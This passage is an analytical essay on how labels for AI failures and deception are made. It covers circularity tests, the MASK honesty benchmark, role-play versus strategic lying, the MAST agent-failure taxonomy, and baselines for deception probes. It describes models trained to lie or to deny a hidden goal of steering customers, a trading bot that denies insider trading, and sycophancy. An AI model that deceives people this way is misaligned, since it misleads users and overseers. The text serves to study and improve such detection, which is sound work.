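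1. Pick candidate inputs, for instance those that correlate most strongly with the label, and fit an additive model to every combination of them.
2. Among the combinations with a D² close to 1, take the one with the simplest model.
3. Fit a model to all the candidates together and check that every input outside the chosen combination now has a curve flat at zero. Hagmann and Riezler call this nullification.

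The last step is needed because many inputs correlate with a label without defining it. With enough data, the fitted curves converge on the rule that produced the labels, and inputs that the rule doesn't use stop affecting the fit.

Hagmann and Riezler applied the test to the 620 intensive-care patients from Schamoni and colleagues' study, with liver scores computed from the table. Bilirubin alone gave a D² of 100%, and its curve reproduced the steps of the definition. Four other inputs (two liver enzymes, a clotting measure and the heart's output) reached 26% without bilirubin, and each made a visible contribution. Adding bilirubin to the model reduced all four curves to zero. The kidney score was harder to fit because it is the larger of two sub-scores, which a sum of curves cannot express exactly. Creatinine and urine output still reached 95%, compared with 25% for the other inputs.

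The test also works on a trained model's predictions, so an outsider can apply it without the training data. A neural network given all 45 measurements predicted liver scores with 98.1% accuracy. An additive model fitted to the network's predictions again dropped every input except bilirubin and reached a D² of 99%. In a follow-up, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, withheld bilirubin from a similar network after training. The network then predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly the accuracy of always predicting 0.

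The follow-up also tested the full Sepsis-3 label. Suspected infection alone gave a D² of 98%, while the other candidates gave 6% without it. The test excluded the SOFA score, although it is half of the definition, because it hardly ever changed the label in this dataset. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a score below 2. The test identifies the inputs that reproduce the labels in a particular dataset, which may be fewer than the definition mentions. The definition dates a suspected infection from the first antibiotics and the first blood culture, both of which doctors order, so the label recorded little more than that a doctor had already suspected an infection.

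A model's results can contradict the definition when its labels come from another source. When Schamoni and colleagues trained a linear model on physicians' judgements, a high platelet count had the second-largest positive weight for sepsis risk, although the SOFA score treats a low count as the danger sign. Weights on correlated inputs can be misleading, but a model trained to reproduce the definition would have been unlikely to show this pattern.

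### From computed labels to judgements

Most deception labels come from someone's judgement, and the circularity test does not directly apply to them. The proof behind nullification requires that a fixed rule produced every label. People who judge transcripts disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so D² could stay well below 1 even if they all shared one theory of deception.

The test also needs a list of candidate inputs. A hospital has 45 named measurements, but a transcript comes with no such list, and a probe receives thousands of unnamed numbers. If annotators tend to mark spy stories as deceptive, the test can reveal this only if someone has included "spy story" as an input. Trying every combination also soon becomes impractical, since five inputs have 31 combinations and 45 have about 35 trillion.

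Some deception datasets label examples by a fixed rule. In Natarajan and colleagues' training data, the instruction determined the label, so an input recording which instruction the model had received would reach a D² of 100% and leave nothing for other inputs to explain. For labels assigned by judgement, a researcher could still list suspicious cues, such as a secret in the prompt or a named role, and measure how much of the labelling they explain. A high figure would be a warning, but the labels could still be unsound if the figure were low, because the list might omit the cue that matters.

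Circularity is harder to spot when a model receives only some of the information used to define the labels. Hagmann and Riezler showed this with software that searches for earlier patents relevant to a new one. They computed the relevance labels from three kinds of link between patents. A network that received all three as inputs had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 100%, and one that received none had 75.9%. A network that received only one of the three, the citations supplied by inventors, scored 83%, and its text-similarity inputs kept much of their influence. That score would not look suspicious, even though part of it came from the labelling rule.

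### Three disputes about what to call deception

To label a transcript as strategic deception, someone has to decide what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions allows a reasonable guess at the third. Observers of an animal can usually assume that it wants food or safety, and work out its beliefs from what it does. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its only action is often the text it produces. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

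It is often unclear whether a model's deception is strategic or conditioned. For example, researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues support this point with examples and argument, not an experiment of their own. If a benchmark mixes the two kinds of deception, a detector that catches every strategic lie might still score poorly because it misses the conditioned ones.

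There is more data on the dispute over role-play. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts models under pressure to lie, to measure honesty separately from accuracy, and reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the MASK prompts, along with prompts written by real developers, and asked whether each was a system prompt they would be likely to see in deployment. Every model except Gemma 3 27B, an open model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. When asked who would most probably write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

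These answers show that a model can recognise an artificial scenario when asked about it, but not that it was treating the scenario as fiction while responding to the prompt. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their question makes the model more likely to be suspicious. The exception matters because, if Gemma finds the prompts believable and Gemini does not, the same false answer might be deceit from Gemma and fiction from Gemini.

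Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a scenario that several studies have used to test deception detectors. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives an illegal tip and may trade on it. If it does, its boss asks whether it had inside information. If the model denies it, it could be trying to fool an overseer or faithfully playing the part of Alpha. The transcript is consistent with both explanations, and no experiment on this scenario has yet distinguished between them.

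A model's own explanation can sometimes help show whether a wrong answer was meant to deceive. An early version of one lie-detection dataset asked multiple-choice biology questions and added that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. The model had to reply with a single letter, and a wrong letter counted as a lie. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. That looks more like a refusal restricted to one letter than an attempt to deceive, although a model that wanted to deceive but was bad at hiding it might write the same thing. The dataset's prompts have since become less heavy-handed.

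One reader replying to Smith and colleagues on the forum LessWrong doubted that the contrast between role-play and real deceit applies to language models. A human actor has a character of their own to return to and will normally drop a role if the stakes become high enough, but a chatbot's usual persona may be only the most probable of many it can produce. On this view, the useful question is whether the model would drop the deceptive role by itself in a serious situation, which is difficult to test without creating one. If the objection is right, the label "mere role-play" depends on a theory about models as much as the label "deceptive" does.

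A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini kept the Qwen identity even after the user told it to stop role-playing, and gave it up only after long interrogation with convincing evidence or in response to prompts that resembled jailbreaks. With MASK's characters, the same request almost always brought back the Gemini identity. The models also generally found the Qwen prompts much more plausible than MASK's. An evaluator would naturally score "I am Qwen" as a lie, despite this evidence that Gemini believed it.

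Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. They reject the alternative that Gemini was just following its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. But a model that was just following its prompt could also respond differently to the two, since telling it to stop pretending cancels an instruction to pretend but not "You are Qwen". Their observation that the effect disappeared for fictional characters and politicians is better evidence, because a model that simply obeyed would presumably have kept those identities too, but they describe it as anecdotal.

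### One transcript under four theories

In one MASK scenario, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. According to the prompt, there has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and power cuts could explain any gaps in the security records. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the President that every document was secure. MASK marks this answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. The four theories below would classify it differently.

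| Theory of this answer | Label | What a detector could learn from such labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: the model wants to be believed | Deceptive | Intent to mislead, or the secrets and cover stories that come with it |
| Conditioned: a secret plus a question from a superior triggers denial | Not strategic | To ignore denials that follow a familiar cue, including planned ones |
| Role-play: the model is writing a scene | Not deceptive | To ignore falsehoods in fiction, including real lies told in a dramatic style |
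| Changed belief: the model now takes the documents to be secure | Honest | To ignore contradictions between the prompt and the answer |

Changed belief is the least likely of these explanations here, because the prompt describes the incident. The stage directions are evidence for role-play, though they don't rule out the others.

The choice of label can decide which detector looks better. Suppose a test set has 200 transcripts: 100 truthful ones, 60 with falsehoods in obviously fictional scenes and 40 with falsehoods in believable settings. One researcher labels all 100 falsehoods as deceptive, while another labels only the 40 in believable settings. Each trains a detector that reproduces their own labels perfectly and so reports a balanced accuracy of 1.00. Neither score shows whether falsehoods in obvious fiction should count as deceptive. When the researchers exchange test labels, the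 first detector finds all 40 of the second researcher's positives but flags 60 of the 160 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. The second detector finds 40 of the first researcher's 100 positives with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70.

### Labelling known falsehoods instead

Researchers can avoid labelling intent by labelling statements that the model believes to be false. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lies this way. A lie-detection researcher defended the approach in another reply to Smith and colleagues. He argued that it is possible to measure whether a model believes many factual statements, and that people should want to know whenever an AI says something it believes is false. He added that he and his co-authors had at first got this wrong in their own benchmark, and corrected it after criticism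 from the Google DeepMind team.

Under this proposal, annotators no longer have to guess at a motive, and known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also see a use for the falsehood detector in interrogation, where an auditor would question a model after a task and run the detector on its replies.

But the annotator still has to establish what the model believes, which is open to dispute in all three cases. The model trained to mislead Alice may know that its answers are wrong, or training may have taught it that her name changes which answer is right. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, "I am Qwen" is false, but Gemini doesn't know that. For role-play, one could argue that the model believes everything a fictional character says is false, including the character's true statements, or that fiction is neither true nor false.

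Researchers usually check what a model believes by asking about it in several ways and seeing whether the answers agree. This works for neutral questions, but a model that is lying may repeat the lie consistently. The researcher then has to infer its belief from its answers in other contexts and assume that the belief did not change from one context to another. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to lie or conceal and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some researchers instead infer beliefs or motives from the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did for their own test models, but this misses any deception that the model doesn't write down.

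Labelling only falsehoods also misses deception by other means. The loan-application model may have described some applicants more harshly without saying anything false. Even plain fabrications can go unlabelled if the procedure checks only one statement. In a MASK scenario about a church with a rodent problem, the procedure checked only whether the model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents. It marked the answer as honest because the model admitted this, even though the model then invented a pest-control company and claimed that the animals never went near the sanctuary.

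To see how common this was, Smith and colleagues had a language model read whole transcripts, including the system prompt, and judge whether the answer contained a lie. Its judgments agreed poorly with MASK's labels overall, and it found lies in many transcripts marked honest. When the researchers checked disagreements by hand, they often thought the language model was right. They point out that such errors matter less for comparing how often different models lie, MASK's original purpose, than for testing a detector on individual transcripts. Using the language model's judgments as the labels would also be circular, because that model would then score 100% by definition.

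The reply succeeds for the narrower theory that a model sometimes states what it does not believe. A falsehood detector that works on new cases supports this theory if researchers have checked the model's beliefs carefully. It gives little reason to prefer strategic deception to conditioned deception, since both can produce known falsehoods. Broader claims also depend on whether the detector generalises. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues found that detectors fine-tuned on lies from open models barely beat prompted ones on unfamiliar kinds of case (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026).

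### Which failures reach a catalogue

Careful labels cannot correct for failures that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent system has 100 coordination failures and 100 failures caused by the limits of its base model. If its operators notice and write up 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the catalogue contains 60 and 20, so coordination accounts for 75% of the entries and only half of the failures. In general,

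*odds in the catalogue = odds among all failures × ratio of the recording rates*

A detector trained on 80% of this catalogue and tested on the rest could reproduce the 75% share without making a single error.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses unusually explicit entry rules to catalogue 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. An incident qualified if it reached the live system, continued for a time while every automated indicator looked normal, and had a completed written analysis of its causes. The catalogue therefore omits crashes that were immediately obvious and failures that were still undetected when the study ended. The recorded failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, but Wu notes that the longest-lasting ones may be missing because nobody had found them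 yet.

A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. This method of discovery favours failures that leave something odd to read. For example, a reader can notice a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, which the language model produced after error messages leaked into the material for a nightly summary. Failures without visible output are much easier to miss. For months, 67 of the system's automatic checks had been running empty code and passing. Skipped operating steps and faulty diagnostic tools form the largest group in the catalogue, with 8 of the 22 incidents, but their share of all failures could be larger or smaller.

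The entry rules also affect some of Wu's conclusions. A review of 15 incidents found that the system's audit could not have fully prevented any of them. Wu's explanation is that audits encode past failures and do not predict new ones. But an incident that the audit prevented would never have entered the catalogue, so a figure close to zero was likely even for a good audit. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, which caught almost none of the incidents, and it applies equally to the audit.

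The form for recording an incident can bring in a theory too. Wu's protocol required each analysis to name a trigger, an amplifier that spread the problem and a concealer that hid it. Wu reports as a finding that nearly every incident had these three layers. Because the analysts had to fill in all three, the pattern would probably have appeared even if the layers weren't real. They may well be real, and Wu argues that repairs which dealt only with the trigger failed to stop recurrences. The same two operators, one human and one AI, also sorted the incidents into classes, and no independent annotator checked their work.

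Operators can estimate the recording rates by planting known failures. Wu's team broke parts of the system to see whether its checks reacted, and discovered the 67 empty checks when one such test failed to raise an alarm. If operators plant 50 failures of each kind and record 30 of one and 10 of the other, the estimated recording rates are 60% and 20%. They can then correct the catalogue's proportions by dividing the count for each kind by its rate. This correction assumes that planted failures are as noticeable as natural ones, and it cannot cover a kind of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

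## Failure taxonomies and automated annotators

MAST began as a description of failures in about 150 runs of multi-agent systems and became an argument that better base models will not be enough to fix them. Cemri and colleagues documented the steps in between, so readers can ask whether each step could have produced evidence against the argument.

### From 150 traces to fourteen modes

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand. They took more than 30 traces, or full run logs, from each of five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which write programs with agents that play roles in a software company. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. Annotators attached short codes to the failures they found, compared each new code with the existing ones, and stopped when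 further traces produced nothing new. Each annotator spent more than 20 hours on this. The team then grouped the codes into failure modes.

Three annotators next checked whether they applied the modes in the same way. Their agreement on the first five traces was poor, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They rewrote definitions and split, merged, added and dropped modes until they agreed about every mode in those traces. Agreement was 0.92 on five fresh traces and 0.84 on another five. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 equals the mean of those two scores.

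The shares below show how the failures labelled in just over 200 traces fell across the taxonomy's three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common mode |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues (system design) | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (14.0%) |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%) |

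OpenAI's o1 labelled the traces that the human annotators had not, using a prompt that defined the failure modes and gave some examples. On the traces from the third round, it matched the human labels on 94% of decisions, with an agreement score of 0.77. Without the examples, the score was 0.58. People also applied the finished taxonomy to two systems that had not been used to develop it, with an agreement score of 0.79. For the conference version, Cemri and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 1,600 annotated traces. In and colleagues class its annotation as a hybrid of human and automated work.

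### What Cohen's kappa measures

All these agreement scores are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects plain agreement for the agreement that would arise by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and *pₑ* is the share expected if each had assigned the same number of labels at random. The counts below are invented but close to o1's published results. They assume five traces with fourteen yes-or-no decisions each, 70 in total.

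| | Humans: mode present | Humans: mode absent |
|---|---|---|
| o1: mode present | 10 | 2 |
| o1: mode absent | 3 | 55 |

The humans and o1 agree on 65 of 70 decisions, so *pₒ* is 0.929. The humans marked 13 modes as present and o1 marked 12, so the probability that both would mark a mode as present by chance is (13/70) × (12/70), or 0.032. The probability that both would mark it as absent is (57/70) × (58/70), or 0.675. The sum, *pₑ*, is 0.707, and kappa is (0.929 − 0.707) / (1 − 0.707), or 0.76. A judge that marked every mode as absent would agree with the humans 81% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

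The five validation traces in the example also cannot cover every failure mode. They have only thirteen positive labels for fourteen modes, so the large-scale labelling would have included at least one mode without any test of whether o1 recognises it.

High kappa means that annotators apply the categories in the same way, but it is not evidence about what causes the failures. If someone replaced the heading "specification issues" with "limits of the base model" and kept the same five modes under it, the annotators would tick the same boxes and every kappa would stay the same. The agreement scores therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the theory that bad design causes the failures. A low kappa would still have been a serious problem, because the counts of each mode would then have depended on who did the labelling.

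Researchers have attributed the same behaviour to different causes. Cemri and colleagues attribute repeated steps to rigid rules about which agent speaks when, and count the repetition as a design problem. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that navigate websites and attributes their repeated actions to the model's poor long-term planning. Both explanations may be right for the systems concerned. But if the repetitions in MAST's traces came from poor planning, the specification group would shrink from 41.8% to 24.6% of failures without any change to the annotators' labels.

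### Which steps could have contradicted the claim

In their introduction, Cemri and colleagues offer the claim about base models as a conjecture. Later, they report as a key finding of their interventions that many failures came from system design and not only from limits of the models. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes the conjecture itself as what "the study finds".

| Step | Result that would have counted against the claim | Was that result possible? |
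|---|---|---|
| Choosing failures to study | Many failures that no redesign could fix | Unlikely, given the focus on patterns that design could improve |
| Grouping codes into modes | A large group for limits of the base model | Yes, though the finished taxonomy has no such group |
| Measuring agreement | None | No |
| Counting modes | Most failures traced to the base model | No, for lack of a category |
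| Changing the design and keeping the model | No improvement | Yes |
| Changing the model and keeping the design | The failures disappear | Yes |

The missing category affects how to interpret the counts. An agent may reason correctly and then do something else simply because its model is weak, yet this mode counts as misalignment between agents. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity for another common mode, disobeying the task specification. Its possible causes, they write, include flawed agent roles, a poor user prompt, and two limits of the model, which may not understand the instruction or may understand it but not comply.

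The researchers try to separate the causes with an example. ChatDev received a request for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. When the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev used one anyway and introduced new errors. They conclude that the fault lies in how the system interprets specifications. But a base model that follows instructions badly would have produced the same two programs. Giving the explicit request to the same model on its own would have been more informative, since a correct program would point to a fault in the system around the model.

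The interventions are the strongest evidence in the paper. Keeping the model (GPT-4o) and the user's requests the same, Cemri and colleagues gave ChatDev's agents clearer role descriptions, and its success rate on programming tasks rose by 9.4 percentage points. Separately, they added a check that the program met the task's overall goal, and success rose by 15.6 points. ChatDev's existing checks had mainly covered the code. If both changes had failed, the design theory would have looked much weaker, so the gains support the view that design contributes to some failures.

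These results give less support to the claim that better models would not be enough. The added check has GPT-4o review its own work again, which might make up for a weak model as easily as for a weak design. If such a check had, say, a 0.8 chance of helping when design is the main problem and a 0.6 chance when the model is, its success would multiply the odds on the design theory by only 1.3. ChatDev also still failed more than half of its tasks after the better of the two changes. Cemri and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that systems need more fundamental redesign, but someone who blamed the base model would have predicted them too. If improvement supports the design theory and lack of improvement calls for deeper redesign, neither result can count against the theory.

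Changing the model while keeping the design is the more direct test. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found characteristic patterns of failure for each base model, and concluded that failures depend on the model as well as on how the architecture handles partial results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* used MAST's labels to compare failed and successful runs for three models. The largest gap was for incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result:

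| Base model | In failed runs | In successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |

With the design held constant, a mode that MAST classes under verification was much rarer for one model than for the others. In the table, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained this mode, so it is often harmless. The mode's definition may also explain part of the gap between failed and successful runs, because a run that ends in a wrong answer nearly always contains a wrong result that an agent could have approved.

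### Rules that settle a label

Many failed runs fit more than one category, so a classifier that has to pick one needs a rule for choosing. Suppose 100 web agents fail. Thirty stop on the wrong page, thirty repeat the same clicks until they run out of time, and forty repeat clicks for a while and then stop on the wrong page. If the rule checks for wrong stops first, the result is 70% wrong stops and 30% loops. Checking for loops first reverses the percentages.

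Wang and colleagues used a fixed order of this kind. Their classifier, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, first checked whether the agent had ended the run with a wrong result, then whether it had repeated itself, then whether it had failed to make a reasonable attempt. Everything else went into "others". Repetition accounted for roughly 42% to 49% of failures in each of the three models they analysed. The order could have inflated that figure at the expense of poor attempts, which the classifier checked for later, but not at the expense of wrong results, which it checked for first.

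They put one example of each category in the classifier's prompt and tested it on 40 runs they had labelled by hand, ten per category. It got 37 right, for a kappa of 0.90. With only ten runs per category, a classifier that is right 74% of the time on one category would still label all ten correctly about one time in twenty. More importantly, the prompt and the test set use the same four categories, so the check tests whether the classifier sorts runs as its designers do and could hardly reveal that the categories were badly drawn.

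Wang and colleagues inferred from the loops that agents need explicit subgoals. Training with rewards for reaching subgoals raised the success rate of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, from 6.4% to 43.0%, above the 38.4% of the best earlier open system. The overall gain fits their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that looping was the main obstacle, because more frequent rewards would probably also help an agent that failed for some other reason.

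Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, is more wary of such labels. The study tested three models on tool use in Polish while storing their weights at decreasing precision, from 8 bits down to 2. All three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, the largest from 71.6% of tasks solved to 4.5%. Prejzner used failure labels with a priority order too, but lists them among four artifacts that shaped the study's conclusions and warns that they are "less determinate than they appear". The main contrast at 2 bits can be stated without ranked labels, since steps and tokens can be counted directly. The largest model mostly gave an invented answer at its first step, while a smaller one typically went on for four steps and about 9,100 tokens.

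Another of the four artifacts shows how a scoring rule can suggest a false cause of failure. Some arithmetic tasks were meant to be solved without tools, and the scoring software failed any run that used one, but the prompt never mentioned the ban. At three levels of precision, the largest model used tools every time, so every run failed. A reader of the failure labels would have had good reason to blame poor instruction-following. After an audit, Prejzner reran the tasks with the ban in the prompt, and performance stayed close to the floor. The models were bad at the tasks, as the original scores suggested, but the original failures were not caused by disobeying an instruction.

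An even smaller detail changed the main result. In an early version, some reference answers had awkward decimals, so a model that rounded partway through a calculation was marked wrong even though it had computed correctly. The collapse appeared between 4 and 3 bits in that version, and between 3 and 2 bits after Prejzner corrected the answers.

### Experts who blame different steps

It is also hard to identify which step caused a failure when more than one agent could have prevented it. In one of MAST's own examples, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent has read documentation that specifies a phone number, but reports only that the login details are wrong. The supervisor never asks why, and the login keeps failing. Cemri and colleagues use this example to illustrate withheld information, and note that the supervisor also failed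 to ask for clarification.

In and colleagues measured how often such cases divide experts. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three annotators, chosen through technical interviews and trial tasks, independently reviewed 289 logs without being shown what a correct run would look like. For every step, they recorded whether it helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. Disagreement reached about 60%, but this figure is not comparable to MAST's high kappas, because MAST's annotators judged only whether a failure mode occurred somewhere in a run and had first discussed the definitions until they agreed.

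In and colleagues describe one analyst who expected the agents to search the web first and blamed the step where they did not, and another who accepted that they started by writing code. A single "correct" label would have hidden the assumption behind it. MP-Bench instead ranks steps by the share of its three annotators who blamed them, so a step that all three blamed comes first.

Wang and colleagues' classifier has the assumption built in. It identifies the decisive error by comparing a failed run with successful runs by other agents and finding the first significant departure. If all the successful runs had searched the web first, the classifier might mark a sensible decision to write code as the cause of the failure, even if the agent went wrong ten steps later.

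Language models disagree about causes as well. In *MAESTRO*, three additional models judged failures from the system's final answer and the correct answer. They sometimes gave different reasons for the same failure, even though they had the same information and definitions.

### Checks from outside the taxonomy

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing a taxonomy with judgements made without it. The best example is AdaMAST, a successor to MAST that generates a new set of failure codes for each agent system (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*). A language model reads the system's traces, proposes codes, and discards those that the traces do not support. Four LLM annotators must then reach a kappa of 0.75 on held-out traces. Cemri and colleagues say that passing this test shows that the codes can be applied consistently, not that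 they are correct.

For evidence of correctness, Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL, a benchmark of 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled with 20 categories separate from AdaMAST's codes. They gave the same panel of language models the same prompts and changed only the vocabulary. The panel's agreement with the engineers on the broad area of failure was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes.

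This result could easily have gone the other way, since one would expect TRAIL's categories to be better at reproducing labels written in those same categories. It is therefore much better evidence for the codes than agreement among annotators who all learned them. But the agreement is only about broad areas, the codes were tailored to TRAIL's traces, and the engineers' labels are also judgements about what went wrong. The result also doesn't show that removing a named problem would have saved the run. Showing that requires repairing the alleged cause and running the system again.

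Using judges from several developers also improved agreement with the engineers, which fell from 0.682 to 0.625 when Cemri and colleagues replaced the mixed panel with four copies of GPT-5.4. In the shared-error formula, a mixed panel lowers *s* for mistakes that come from one developer's models, but not for mistakes in the code definitions, which every judge reads.

Changing only the vocabulary can also show whether a taxonomy is useful in practice. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent stop at fixed points and check its own work on 50 software problems. Without any checks, it solved 50% of them. Free-form self-criticism raised this to 60%, a checklist of MAST's fourteen modes to 68%, and AdaMAST's codes to 70%. In this single run, MAST's lead over free-form criticism was four problems, and AdaMAST's lead over MAST was one. The results suggest that MAST's modes are good reminders of what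 to look for, which they could be even if the theory about their causes were wrong.

AdaMAST's codes also raise doubts that any one list captures the real types of failure. Among the sets of codes generated for six domains, two sets shared on average only 14% of their combined distinct codes. The overlap rose to 50% when the researchers mapped the codes to broader families. They write that there is no hidden true taxonomy to discover, but they do sort codes by remedy: repair the software around the agents, change an agent's role, or supply knowledge about the task. Like MAST, this scheme has no category for failures whose remedy is a better model.

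An "other" category would at least show how many failures fit none of the named categories, if researchers report its size. Wang and colleagues' classifier has one, and AdaMAST's agreement test requires coverage of at least 0.70 and adds codes for failures that the existing ones miss. These measures are needed because taxonomies are used on systems they were not made for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes agents that overlook a capable partner, or choose one because of how its description is worded, and finds no counterpart for either failure in MAST. An annotator with only MAST's fourteen modes would have to force such cases into one of them or leave them out.

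A larger "other" category also makes the remaining shares less certain. If 40% of failures are labeled as design problems and 5% as "other", the true share of design problems is between 40% and 45%, assuming that every failure outside "other" is labeled correctly. With 30% in "other", the true share could be between 40% and 70%.

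## Baselines and thresholds

A detector learns whatever separates the transcripts labelled as failures from the reference cases its builders treat as normal. Changing the reference cases can therefore change what the detector learns, even if the failures and their labels stay the same.

Suppose a model plays a used-car seller. Its prompt contains an inspection report stating that the brakes are worn, but when a buyer asks about them, the model answers, "The brakes are fine." A researcher with many deceptive transcripts like this one needs honest ones for comparison.

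| Reference cases | Example | What the detector could learn | Theory that the contrast can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The model gives a user a soup recipe | Selling, role-play, secrets, falsehood or intent | Hardly any, since almost every theory predicts success |
| Honest role-play | The same seller admits that the brakes are worn | Falsehood, conflict with the report, or loyalty to the seller's interests | That the detector only recognises role-play |
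| Sincere error | The report wrongly passes the brakes, and the seller repeats it | Knowledge that the answer is false, or the word "worn" in the report | That the detector only recognises false statements |

Failures are easiest to distinguish from ordinary text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that detect malicious requests, including some whose benign training examples came from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. These probes identified 99% to 100% of the malicious prompts in four test sets. On cleaned versions of the same prompts, which controlled for surface patterns, their accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. The probes had mostly learned typical phrasing and trigger words.

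Honest role-play removes the difference in setting, but the wording of the answer can still reveal the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tests deception probes on two complementary sets. In the first, each of 27 scenarios has an honest and a deceptive version with the same question and answer, and only the facts in the system prompt differ, so a probe that used only the answer's wording would score 0.5. In the second, each of 371 scenarios has an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, so a probe that used only the scenario would score 0.5.

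Sincere errors are useful because they are false without being lies. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, counts an agent's reliance on a corrupted tool result as a negative case if the agent had no reason to distrust the result. Smith and colleagues mention that such errors arise naturally when a model is asked about events after its training data ends. The prompt then contains no contradicting fact for a detector to pick up. But these errors mostly occur in plain question-answering, so using them as references for the car seller would reintroduce the difference in setting.

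None of the three contrasts separates strategic from conditioned deception. Separating them would require reference cases in which the model states a known falsehood as a learned response to a cue, and a way to confirm that the falsehood was conditioned rather than strategic.

A few well-chosen reference cases can expose a shortcut but still let a probe that uses it score well. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right. A probe that only recognised agreement would score these the same as the sycophantic examples, but it would rank the other 71% below them, giving an AUROC of 0.855. Without the cases of correct agreement, its AUROC would be 1.00. A sycophancy probe therefore has to score well above 0.855 on such data to show that it detects more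 than agreement.

The closest baseline for a lie is the same statement made by a model for which it is true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. One line in the system prompt gave the customer's tier, so the same denial was a lie to enterprise customers but true for free-tier customers.

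They trained their probe on a large collection of other falsehoods. With enterprise customers, it separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free-tier customers, where both kinds of denial were true, the AUROC was 0.745. A pure lie detector would have scored 0.5 there, so the subject of Bird Labs, or some trace of the training, still raised the score. The effect was fairly small in practice, since a threshold that caught 94% of the lies flagged only 2% of the true denials.

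### Detectors trained only on normal cases

An anomaly detector seems to avoid these problems because it needs no labelled failures. It learns what normal activations or logs look like and scores new cases by how far they depart from them. One common method computes the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* of the normal activations, then scores a new activation vector *x* as

*distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*

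With a single measurement, the score is the number of standard deviations from the mean, squared. If normal cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a case at 16 is 3 standard deviations away and scores 9.

The method assumes that the normal sample is free of failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 supposedly normal transcripts contain a failure nobody noticed, and that those 50 have the highest scores. If the researcher sets the threshold to flag 1% of the sample, it flags only ten of the 50. On new cases of the same kind, the detector would miss about 80% of failures. More generally, when hidden failures make up more of the sample than the share flagged,

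*highest possible hit rate = share of the sample flagged / share of hidden failures*

Failures in Wu's personal-assistant system went unnoticed for weeks, and a detector fitted to logs from those weeks would have learned to treat the failures as normal operation.

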